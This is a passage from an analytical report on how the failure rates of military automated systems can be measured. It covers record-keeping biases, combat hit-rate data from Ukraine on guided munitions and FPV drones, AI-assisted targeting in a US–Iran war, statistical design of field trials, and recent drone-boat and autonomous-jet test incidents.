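Near misses are especially likely to be missing from records. Anecdotal reports describe Patriots almost firing on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War because the system had trouble classifying and identifying them in automatic mode. A proper log of those cases would have given the Army evidence before the fatal shootdowns of 2003. Near misses, including those in tests, can also show whether a repair has worked, but a record limited to real shootdowns would omit them. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns had been corrected,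 but Hawley reported a year later that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the test script.

Secrecy keeps other cases out of public records, or delays their release for decades. In 1979, American warning computers showed a major Soviet nuclear attack after someone loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. One detail of that coincidence comes from a secret military history that the US government later partly declassified. Failures from which an enemy could learn how to defeat a system are the most likely to stay secret, so public records probably understate failures in contested environments.

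Legal privilege can keep the cause of an accident out of the public record. US forces can run a confidential safety investigation alongside a separate legal one that produces the public report. Witnesses speak more freely when they know their statements won't be used to punish them, which helps the service prevent future accidents. But if an operator admits only in confidence that he had forgotten which mode the machine was in, outsiders who rely on the public report may miss that cause or code it as unknown.

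Changes in accident categories can produce a false trend. The US Defense Department puts an accident in its most serious class, Class A, if the damage exceeds a set cost, which it raised from $2 million to $2.5 million in October 2019. An accident that did $2.2 million of damage would have counted as Class A in September 2019 but not in October. Analysts can correct for this by applying one inflation-adjusted threshold to every year, but differences in the price of the systems are harder to correct for. A drone that costs a few thousand dollars could crash every day without the damage to the drone itself ever reaching the Class A threshold, while a single crash of an expensive drone would reach it.

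Boards of inquiry also tend to look at operators more closely than at designers. Ding argues that this is partly because military operators usually staff the boards and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page official Vincennes report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the people responsible for its software avoided punishment. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a clear example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

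If operators make more mistakes on hard missions, and investigators stop looking for causes once they find a mistake, the records will show human error rising with mission difficulty even where a bad display caused the mistakes. Analysts can check for this by comparing different organizations' reports on the same accident. After the USS John S. McCain's 2017 collision, the Navy at first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board also blamed the ship's controls.

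Dramatic accidents attract more investigators, which affects how complex they appear in the records. A drone that crashes in an empty field may get a one-line report giving "software fault" as the cause. An accident that kills ten people gets several inquiries, and each may find another contributing cause. The fatal accident will then look more complicated than the crash in the field, even if their histories were equally complicated. To avoid this bias, an analyst could investigate a random sample of minor failures as thoroughly as the major ones, or code only the causes that a short investigation would have found.

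### What incident databases can offer in 2026

Public lists of computer accidents are much older than the current interest in AI. Sammarco cites one that had documented more than 400 accidents by 1995. Researchers can use such lists to find cases, as Ding did with the archive of a risk forum. The AI Incident Database, which includes the drone boat accident and the chatbot report, is useful in the same way if researchers check the original reports and separate confirmed events from allegations. Like other such lists, it has no exposure figures, so more entries in 2026 than in 2025 could mean more failures, more systems in use or more journalists writing about them.

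Military flight records are better for estimating rates, because air forces log flight hours. But an hour over an empty training range counts the same as an hour in heavy jamming, so to compare rates across conditions, an analyst has to link every flight, with or without an accident, to a mission log. Armed forces also generally don't count damage from direct enemy action as an accident. A drone that crashes into a hillside because of jamming could be recorded as an accident or as a combat loss, or as neither if nobody finds the wreck.

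Defence ministries may have joined these records internally. They could publish the number of missions and failures for each combination of mission difficulty, environment and enemy interference. This would let outsiders test the claim without the ministries having to release any accident report. Small counts might still reveal a weakness, so a ministry might have to combine data from several years or several types of drone, but that could hide a sudden jump in failures after an enemy found a new way to attack.

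## Using performance data from combat

Armed forces rarely record losses to enemy action as accidents, so accident records are of little use for estimating how many failures an enemy adds. Combat is the only setting where the opponent can use every jammer, decoy and gun he has and works hard to find out which of them succeed. But combat data are hard to use. Crews count hits when they have time, and many of the people who release the counts want money or weapons, which may bias what they report. Commanders also don't fire the same weapon at the same target with and without jamming, so the effect of jamming is hard to isolate.

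The most useful published figures come from the war in Ukraine. They cover satellite-guided weapons, which drift off course when Russia jams their navigation, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which crash or miss when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

### Satellite-guided weapons

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. Inertial sensors track its movement, and GPS signals correct the errors that build up. Russian jammers can drown out those signals or "spoof" them by sending false ones that lead the shell astray.

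The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that, according to confidential assessments by Ukraine's military command, the share of Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell from more than 50% early in 2023 to less than 10% within months. New York Times reporters wrote in The Japan Times (2024) that they had seen one confidential report and heard a description of another. According to Kyiv Post, the analysts covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. The failure rate therefore roughly doubled, from 45% to 94%, while misses per hit rose from 0.8 to nearly 16.

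American experience gave no reason to expect this. US units had fired 202 Excaliburs in Iraq and Afghanistan by October 2010, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, put their reliability at 87% in both wars. It reported 97% for a later version in an operational test. Reliability measures whether a shell works properly, not whether it hits, so these figures aren't an exact baseline. They do show that a weapon can seem dependable before it faces a capable jammer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes electronic warfare in Iraq and Afghanistan as minimal or absent.

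The 6% figure is less certain than the 55%. Ukraine's analysts relied on people or drones to see where shells landed. They cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that many went unobserved. Suppose crews fired 100 shells in a month and observers saw 50 land, with 3 hits. The observed hit rate would be 6%, but the rate for all 100 could be from 3% to 53%. Even if the observed shells were typical, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 17%.

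The reported costs also don't quite match the fall in the success rate from 55% to 6%. If the price of a shell stayed the same, that fall would have raised the cost per successful strike about ninefold, but the cost reportedly rose about sixfold over the same months, from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

Jamming may not be the only cause. According to the Post, some guided shells from other Western countries don't use GPS but also became less effective, for unclear reasons. Kyiv Post suggests crews may have skipped some of Excalibur's time-consuming programming, or drones may have supplied inaccurate target coordinates. It also notes that neither newspaper explained how close a shell had to land to count as a hit.

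The use of JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, shows how quickly the two sides adapted. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May, but Russia strengthened its countermeasures and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. The rate was still above 60% for much of the year.

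Losing GPS doesn't fully explain the largest misses. According to US Air Force figures cited by Kyiv Post, half of JDAMs should land within 30 metres without GPS if the aircraft supplies an accurate starting position and the bomb falls for no more than 100 seconds. A 20-metre miss is therefore normal, but a one-kilometre miss suggests spoofing, a poor starting position or some other fault. Kyiv Post notes that Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets may not be able to give the bomb the enhanced GPS capability that Western aircraft provide.

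The GBU-39, a small American bomb, did much better. Nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets. Ukraine's analysts credited its small surface area, which makes it harder to detect and intercept. That would help it get past air defences, but it wouldn't protect it from false GPS signals. The bomb also arrived only in November 2023, so the Russians had at most about six months to respond before the last assessments. A version launched from the ground proved ineffective. The Pentagon's acquisition chief said an adapted weapon, which experts took to be this one, had failed because of jamming and other tactical and logistical problems.

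Ukraine's analysts didn't assess the guided rockets that HIMARS launchers fire. One senior official called HIMARS "completely ineffective" after Russia deployed its jammers. Kyiv still considers the rockets effective, even though they miss by 15 metres or more when jammed. Whether such an error is a failure depends on the target. Another official said a 10-metre error puts a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge in the water, but the same error might matter little against a large ammunition depot.

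| Weapon | Reported hit rate | Period | Number counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | 55% in January 2023, 6% in August | December 2022 to August 2023 | Nearly 3,000 fired, many unobserved |
| JDAM bomb | Above 60% for much of the year, lowest in July | From February 2023 | Not reported |
| GBU-39 dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% | From November 2023 to April 2024 at the latest | Not reported |
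| HIMARS guided rocket | None | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Ukraine's military command produced all of these rates. The officials who discussed them with the Post wanted to draw attention to their army's needs, so they had a reason to stress failures. The GBU-39's good result suggests that the assessments weren't just complaints, but outsiders can't check the counts.

The Excalibur and JDAM figures are good evidence that an enemy can make a guided weapon fail much more often. They don't show whether failures increase more on hard missions than on easy ones, because the published rates don't separate the two.

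### First-person-view drones

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, gives an unusually detailed count. He served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and recorded how its sorties ended:

| Result | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| The drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
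| It hit, but the warhead didn't explode | About 10% |
| The Ukrainians' own jamming brought it down | About 3% |
| Another drone interfered with its signal | At least 3% |
| Other causes, such as dead batteries and pilots' mistakes | About 10%, by subtraction |

Excluding the sorties lost to enemy jamming, the hit rate would be 43 out of 69, or 62%, which is a rough estimate of how the team would have done without jamming. It assumes that the jammed drones would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, but Russian units place small jammers around valuable equipment, and that equipment may be harder to hit even without jamming.

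The 43% also leaves out missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. With those included, Jajcay puts the success rate between 20% and 30%. That would mean the team declined between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew. The 43% therefore mostly describes missions that the team thought it could complete, although commanders sometimes insisted on flying into probable jamming.

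Most of those missions were also fairly easy. The vast majority of targets had already been hit by another weapon, such as a mortar. Strikes that only an FPV drone could have carried out made up less than a tenth of the total. Jajcay's article doesn't give the number of sorties, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

Two other accounts of FPV drones both cite rates of 30–50%, but for different groups. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30–50%, mainly because of jamming, and could be as low as 10% for new pilots. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10–15% of the time and that only highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%.

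The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* relays a Russian anti-drone unit's claim that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets. This is close to the figure CSIS heard from Ukrainian operators, but the Russian unit was describing its own success in one area. A defender also may not be able to tell whether his jammer or a dead battery brought a drone down.

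### Drones that complete the attack themselves

If the radio link is the weak point, a drone that can finish its attack without one should fail less often under jamming. A pilot still flies most such drones to the area, finds the target and locks on to it. In the last step, called terminal guidance, onboard software follows the target through the camera and steers the drone into it.

CSIS explains why locking on to a target should help a drone get past jamming. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of about 200–300 metres, while a module made by the Ukrainian company ZIR System locks on from a kilometre away, so the drone no longer needs the pilot by the time it enters the jammed area. Larger jammers can cut the link before the pilot has found a target. For this situation, another product, VGI-9, has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed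 area.

Steckler takes the rise from 10–20% to 70–80% for drones with AI-assisted navigation from this CSIS report. CSIS is an independent think tank, but it drew on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, so the figure probably reflects what they said rather than a count by outside observers. In July 2024, the Ukrainian official cited by Reuters had already predicted a hit rate of about 80% for AI-operated drones. Developers also claim 80%, but frontline commanders report mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which summarised a *Forbes* article.

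| Drones | Reported success | Who supplied the figure | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FPV team, 2024–25 | 43%, or 20–30% with declined missions | Jajcay, a team member | Sorties flown, or missions requested |
| Most FPV units, July 2024 | 30–50% | A Ukrainian official, to Reuters | Strikes on target |
| Typical small FPV drones, reported in 2025 | 10–15%, or 30–50% with skilled pilots | Operators interviewed by CSIS | Missions |
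| FPV drones near Bakhmut | 10% | A Russian anti-drone unit | Drones that reached their target |
| Drones with onboard guidance, reported in 2025 | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews with soldiers and makers | Targets engaged |
| Drones with onboard guidance, reported in 2025 | 80% | Developers | A claimed hit rate |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. A rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is at least threefold. But if the guided drones went mainly to skilled pilots, who already succeed 30–50% of the time, the rise would be between 1.4-fold and 2.7-fold.

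By Jajcay's figures, if onboard guidance had saved every drone that his team lost to enemy jamming, and all of them had then hit and exploded, the success rate would have been 74%. Reaching 80% would have required guidance to prevent other failures too, such as pilots' mistakes. That is possible, since people find it difficult to steer the last stretch, but guidance software can't prevent failures caused by faulty warheads.

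The two sets of figures may also define success differently. Jajcay counted a hit only if the drone identified the right target, struck it and exploded. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of its target, and that VGI-9 works best against large targets such as tanks and artillery. A drone that struck a trench two metres from the intended spot might meet the Ukrainian forces' expectation but not count as a hit for Jajcay.

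When CSIS published its figures, few of these drones were in use. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of its drones that year, though the true total may have been much higher, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ukraine's military reportedly wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. Units may have saved them for promising missions, in which case the hit rate could fall as the drones become common. They may just as easily have saved them for targets that jamming had made impossible for other drones to hit, which would make the reported rate more impressive.

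Later accounts from soldiers support the idea that guidance helps. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one Ukrainian pilot said his unit couldn't have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without guidance. But Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which Steckler attributes to people still outperforming the fully autonomous systems available.

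Onboard guidance probably lowers the failure rate where jammers cut the link near the target, but how much is uncertain. If automation helps under jamming, failures should rise more slowly among guided drones than among unguided ones as jamming gets heavier. The published figures can't show whether this happens because they don't separate jammed missions from unjammed ones.

### How selection and adaptation distort the rates

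The missions that Jajcay's team declined are one example of selection. Commanders can also hide the effect of jamming by giving hard missions to their best crews. Suppose a drone has these hit rates:

| | Light jamming | Heavy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled crews | 70% | 45% |
| New crews | 40% | 15% |

Heavy jamming lowers the hit rate of both skilled and less skilled crews by 25 percentage points. But if skilled crews fly 20% of the missions in light jamming and 80% in heavy jamming, the overall hit rate falls only from 46% to 39%. An analyst who didn't know which crews flew each mission would conclude that jamming has little effect.

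Choosing easier targets has a similar effect. Ukrainian long-range drones have become better at finding sites without air defences, but only about 10% of those sent to well-defended sites reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports a study by the British think tank RUSI. If planners send more drones to undefended sites, the overall success rate will rise even if no drone gets better at penetrating defences.

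Rates can also change faster than anyone can collect enough data to measure them. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine has about two weeks at peak efficiency before countermeasures emerge. A radio lasts about three months before engineers have to reprogram or replace it. The head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling.

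Attackers can improve just as quickly. Ukrainian Air Force officials said that 15% of Russian drones reached their targets between April and June 2025, up from 5% in the first quarter (Petriv, *Russia’s Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*), so a half-year average would not describe either quarter well.

The same product name can refer to different versions of a system. The American company Skydio found that Russian jamming easily defeated its X2 drone, which couldn't change frequencies. Its staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while developing a successor that switches frequencies and navigates without GPS. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound, take about a week to collect recordings of a new type of drone, then update every station remotely. Analysts who pool results from before and after such an update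 are combining data from two different systems.

The recorded cause of a loss is often a guess. When an FPV pilot's screen goes blank, an enemy jammer may have cut the link, but a hill, a friendly jammer or a broken transmitter could also be the cause. Jajcay attributes 31 losses per 100 sorties to enemy jamming. If 10 of those had other causes, the correct figure would be 21. The hit rate would stay the same, but an engineer would draw different conclusions about what to fix.

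Finally, both sides choose what to publish. Jajcay says that the impressive strikes in online videos are rare exceptions. Makers of guidance modules want to sell them, and jamming units want credit for every drone that falls. Checking who gains from a number helps, but it doesn't provide data on the missions that went unreported. Outsiders can't calculate a unit's failure rate if it films only its successful attacks, even if the unit is truthful.

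### Records that would allow a fair comparison

An analyst could learn much more by comparing the same type of drone, with the same software version, in the same sector over the same few weeks, on days with and without jamming. The unit would log every mission that commanders requested, including those it declined, along with the crew's experience and the type of target. It would also need to measure jamming independently of whether the drone was lost. VGI-9 already displays the radio signal's strength and its ratio to background noise, so a screen recording would show how heavy the interference was before contact ended.

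Jammed and unjammed days may still differ in other ways, because the Russians decide when to jam and may do so when they are attacking or protecting something valuable. Matching missions by target and by the amount of fighting nearby would remove some, but not all, of this difference.

The unit has more control over its own software, so it could equip all its drones with terminal guidance and choose at random whether to switch it on when the pilot could reach the target either way. Skilled crews and easy targets would then be spread roughly evenly between strikes with guidance and strikes without it. Commanders would reasonably refuse to do this for urgent missions, so the result would apply mainly to routine ones.

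Such a trial wouldn't need many drones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 40% and 60%, researchers would need about 100 sorties in each group. Testing whether jamming hurts piloted drones more than guided ones requires four groups, with each kind of drone flown with and without jamming. Detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in how much jamming lowered the two kinds' hit rates would take nearly 200 sorties per group, or about 750 in total. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, so finding enough flights would be easier than keeping consistent records during a battle.

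### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

Software that helps people choose targets is harder to evaluate than a drone. If a strike hits the wrong building, the software may have misidentified it, the intelligence may have been out of date, a person may have overruled a correct suggestion, or the weapon may have missed.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is an important test of such software. In a study published by the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, Steckler reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System sped up American targeting and that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steckler concludes that AI systems significantly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes but didn't bring strategic success.

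None of these numbers measures accuracy. The rise in daily targeting processes after Maven added Claude and the number of targets struck both measure speed. Steckler compares the bombing of Iran to that of Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of success.

An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers. If it was an error, it is the gravest one known. Steckler reports that the strike is under formal investigation, but he mentions it while discussing the rules on the use of force and doesn't attribute a role to Maven or Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, insists that they follow the law of armed conflict "to a T". Investigators would have to use records made before the strike, not the number of deaths, to establish whether software proposed the school as a target, whether it had the right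 information, and what the people who approved the strike knew.

Speed could increase the number of errors even if the software were no less accurate than the process it replaced. If one target in a thousand were wrong, 1,000 targets a day would include one wrong target on average, and 5,000 would include five. At 5,000 a day, the same number of reviewers working the same hours would also have a fifth as much time for each target. That might be enough if the software took over routine work such as retrieving images, but not if reviewers needed the time to question doubtful targets.

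To calculate an error rate, investigators would need a log of every target the software proposed, including those that people rejected. The log would have to include the software's assessment of each target, the evidence it displayed, how long each reviewer spent and what they changed. Investigators would then have to check a random sample of targets after the strikes, because a review limited to strikes that caused an outcry would miss strikes on empty buildings.

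## Running field tests and exercises

In a field test, unlike in combat, the testers decide when to jam and which missions to fly. They can send the same drone over the same route with and without jamming, and have a person fly it for comparison. Field tests are somewhat less realistic than combat, because safety rules forbid much of what an enemy would do.

### Early tests of ground robots

In Carlson and Murphy's 2005 review of ten studies, ground robots used in the field averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Eight of the studies were field tests by an Army test office at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, one covered two years of regular use of 13 robots, and one covered the search of the World Trade Center ruins in 2001. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour, a robot that averages 6 hours between failures has a 72% chance of completing a two-hour mission without one, and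 a robot that averages 20 hours has a 90% chance.

The main cause of failure varied between studies. In one, half of the failures were in the parts that act on the surroundings, such as tracks, while in another 54% were in the control system. Carlson and Murphy also found that designers had built robots for a narrow range of conditions, and that radio range was short. Both problems should cause more failures in difficult surroundings. But the studies used different robots, tasks and sites, so a high failure rate could reflect hard conditions or an unreliable robot. A trial can separate these two causes by testing the same robot in all the conditions.

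### A trial that separates the factors

Suppose testers want to know when a drone that looks for trucks fails. They might choose four factors with two levels each:

| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Photograph a parked truck from a set route | Search a valley and follow a moving truck |
| Surroundings | Flat ground in mild weather | Steep ridges in extreme heat |
| Opponent | None | A team with jammers and decoys |
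| Control | A remote pilot | Onboard software |

These make 16 combinations. The first flights should start from the easiest mission and change one factor at a time, because the team has to know that the drone is safe to fly before making everything hard at once. These flights also show the effect of each factor alone.

Testers can't learn how task difficulty and surroundings interact from tests that make only one of them hard at a time. Suppose a drone fails on 5% of the easiest missions, 15% when only the task is hard and 20% when only the surroundings are. If the extra failures add up, it will fail on 30% of missions where both are hard. If it fails on 50% instead, the combination causes 20 failures per 100 missions that neither factor causes by itself. Testers would find this interaction only by flying missions where both are hard.

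The main trial should therefore cover the whole grid in random order. If the hard missions always came last, the crews would be more practiced and the motors more worn by then, and either change could be mistaken for an effect of difficulty. Testers should also freeze the software until the trial ends, for the same reason.

A full grid also needs fewer missions than changing one factor at a time. With 10 missions in each of the 16 combinations, the team flies 160 missions and can compare 80 with 80 for each of the four factors. To make comparisons of the same size by changing one factor at a time, the team would need 80 baseline missions and 80 more for each factor, or 400 in total. However, the grid measures each factor's average effect across the other conditions, which can be misleading if the factors interact strongly.

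For each mission, the team should record the outcome, the phase in which any failure happened, and every contributing cause. It should also log missions that crews declined or cut short. Pilots often can't tell why a drone stopped responding, so the team should check their reports against data from the machine. The Army's test command did this for its new command network in a 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). When a soldier reported a faulty application, evaluators searched the system's digital logs for the cause.

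### How many missions it takes

The number of missions depends on the size of the difference the testers want to detect. For two conditions with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices. One is 80% power, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The other is the 5% significance level, meaning that if there is no difference, the trial will wrongly report one 5% of the time. To tell a failure rate of 20% from one of 40%:

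n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.20² ≈ 80

So the team needs about 80 missions in each condition, or 160 in all. Many test programmes could afford that.

Showing that failures rise more steeply against an opponent is much harder. Suppose that without an opponent the failure rate goes from 10% on easy missions to 20% on hard ones, and with an opponent from 20% to 40%. The rise is 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second, so the trial has to detect a difference of 10 points between the two rises. All four rates now add uncertainty:

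n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 510

That is 510 missions in each of four conditions, or about 2,040. The quantity of interest is half as large as before, which quadruples the number of missions, and the two additional rates account for the rest of the increase. (Failures double in both cases, so anyone who measures the rise as a ratio would find no interaction here at all.)

A team that flew only 80 missions in each of the four conditions would have about a 20% chance of detecting this interaction, because a trial that small can reliably detect only an interaction of about 25 percentage points or more. The team would probably report "no significant interaction", which readers could easily take as evidence against the claim.

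These numbers assume that missions are independent. They often aren't, because missions on the same day share the weather, the crew and any badly calibrated equipment. If each day's missions all take place in one condition, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of missions per day and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10 missions a day and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 80 missions become about 150 and 510 become about 970. Mixing the conditions within each day avoids most of this, because a bad day then affects all of them about equally.

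At 20 missions a day, 2,040 missions would take 102 days. Testers with less time can make the hard conditions harder, which should increase the differences they are looking for. They can also record how far each drone missed by, which provides more information than recording only a hit or a miss.

### An opponent who is free to adapt

A jammer set to a fixed power is a test condition like heat or dust. It allows a controlled experiment, but it doesn't show how an adversary would try to make the drone fail. To learn that, testers need an opposing team that can see the results of its attempts and change its methods.

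An opposing team that learns during testing makes the results harder to analyze statistically. Once the team finds a trick that works, it will keep using it, so 40 missions against one team are much less informative than 40 independent missions. An unusually clever team could also make a good drone look bad. Testers can reduce both problems by using several opposing teams that don't share what they learn, and by recording how many missions each team has already played.

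Testers should also keep flying some missions against the fixed jammer throughout the trial, so that they can separate the crews' improvement from the opponent's. Suppose that over two weeks the failure rate falls from 20% to 15% on those missions but rises from 20% to 35% against the free opponent. This would mean that the crews have improved but the opponent has improved faster.

No published military test comes close to this design. The recent cases below were demonstrations, development tests and large exercises, but they can still show how machines fail and under what conditions.

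### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

The US Navy had three publicly reported problems with drone boats off California in the summer of 2025. The first, the accident listed in the AI Incident Database, happened on 23 June as a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor. According to the Navy statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the vessel received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. The vessel sped past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

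In the second incident, in July, one drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat, Reuters reported. A video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding over the other's foredeck, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025). The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

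The causes are only partly public. The Navy didn't tell DefenseScoop whether a person or a technical fault had caused the June command. An anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied such software.

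The third problem was a common-mode failure. In August, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen drone boats adrift for almost an hour, according to NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*, which carries a later Reuters investigation. The boats would have lost their connection however easy or hard their task was.

One detail in the Navy's documents suggests that failures can grow with the size of the task. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, quotes a finding that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". If each boat uses part of a limited connection, ten boats could work well and twenty could fail together. Testers could find that limit by adding boats one at a time in calm water with no opponent.

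The three events give little support to the idea that failures come mainly from hard conditions. None involved an enemy, and the June accident happened under tow in a harbour. The July collision is the most likely of the three to have resulted from complexity, because two companies' boats were operating in the same test. Without the number of test runs, nobody can tell whether runs with several boats failed more often than runs with one.

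### A crash just after take-off

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert shortly after take-off. General Atomics is developing the semi-autonomous jet to fly alongside the US Air Force's piloted fighters. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company concluded in its review that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The autopilot was a new high-performance design for this prototype, the company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. General Atomics announced its return to flight on 21 May, after software changes.

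Taking off from a home runway with no enemy nearby is one of the easier parts of a combat aircraft's mission. If the plan for later in the flight was ambitious, though, an analyst who scored whole missions might count a crash during takeoff as a failure on a hard mission. Recording the phase in which each failure occurred prevents this mistake.

Take-off failures can hide a steep rise in other failures, because every mission includes a take-off. Suppose 2% of flights fail at take-off, and of the rest, 1% fail later on easy missions and 4% on hard ones. The total failure rate is then about 3% on easy missions and 6% on hard ones, so it only doubles even though the failure rate after take-off quadruples.

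The aircraft later succeeded at a more demanding task. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December 2026, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave. Engineers had changed the aircraft's software since the crash, so this success doesn't mean that it is more reliable in hard phases than in easy ones. The test also used a digital target in secluded airspace, so no real aircraft was trying to escape or shoot back.

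Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. He has a point, since a fault that destroys an uncrewed prototype in testing does less harm than the same fault in a fleet at war. But the policy means that failure rates from early tests will be higher than those in service, even if the missions in service are harder.

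### One strike on a Swedish range

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone came from a BAE Systems Bofors programme for cheap loitering munitions and ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that no human helped it choose or attack the target. But the drone was supervised rather than fully autonomous in this test, because people had set the limits of the mission beforehand, a pilot stood by without having to step in, and the drone stayed connected throughout.

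The demonstration shows that software on a small drone can carry out the whole sequence, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the software would succeed. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any true success rate from 2.5% to 100%. The public account also doesn't include the number of rehearsals.

TechRadar suggests that a drone like this, which doesn't need a link, would be essentially immune to jamming. That is plausible for the control link, but a jammer might still interfere with the drone's navigation, and this flight tested neither. A useful follow-up would repeat the strike with the link cut. Testers could then add decoy vehicles and move to a summer forest, first separately and then together. The change of setting would be useful because a dark vehicle on snow may be unusually easy to find.

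### Heat, ridges and jamming at Fort Irwin

Project Convergence-Capstone 6, the exercise in which evaluators compared soldiers' reports with digital logs, ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California. The Army used it mainly to test Next Generation Command and Control, a network that gives commanders shared data and AI tools, but soldiers also tried drones, driverless trucks and other equipment. The soldiers faced the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which is based at the training centre there to play the enemy. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* lists more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations.

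Reports differ on the size of the exercise and on the heat. Borgeson (2026), in the Army article *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, counts over 9,700 participants, which DVIDS rounds to about 10,000. DefenseScoop's figure of more than 8,500 covers only the 4th Infantry Division.

The reported temperatures are harder to reconcile. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who directed the exercise, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature at the site was 106°F (41°C) shortly before the start. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) repeats a figure of 50.5°C (123°F) from the British newspaper The Telegraph. That gap is large for a study of overheating, and neither figure would be much use because the analyst needs the temperature beside each machine when it failed.

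Soldiers' accounts make it possible to separate three kinds of difficulty:

| Condition | What went wrong | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Bolt-M drones overheated, batteries struggled and Starlink terminals passed less data | A water-cooled drone flew day and night, and wet T-shirts cooled the terminals |
| Ridges | Drones' connections lagged or dropped | Soldiers moved the antenna uphill, or a spotter guided the drone back |
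| Jamming | Video feeds became unreliable | Flying higher restored the feed, and a Shadow drone kept its link |

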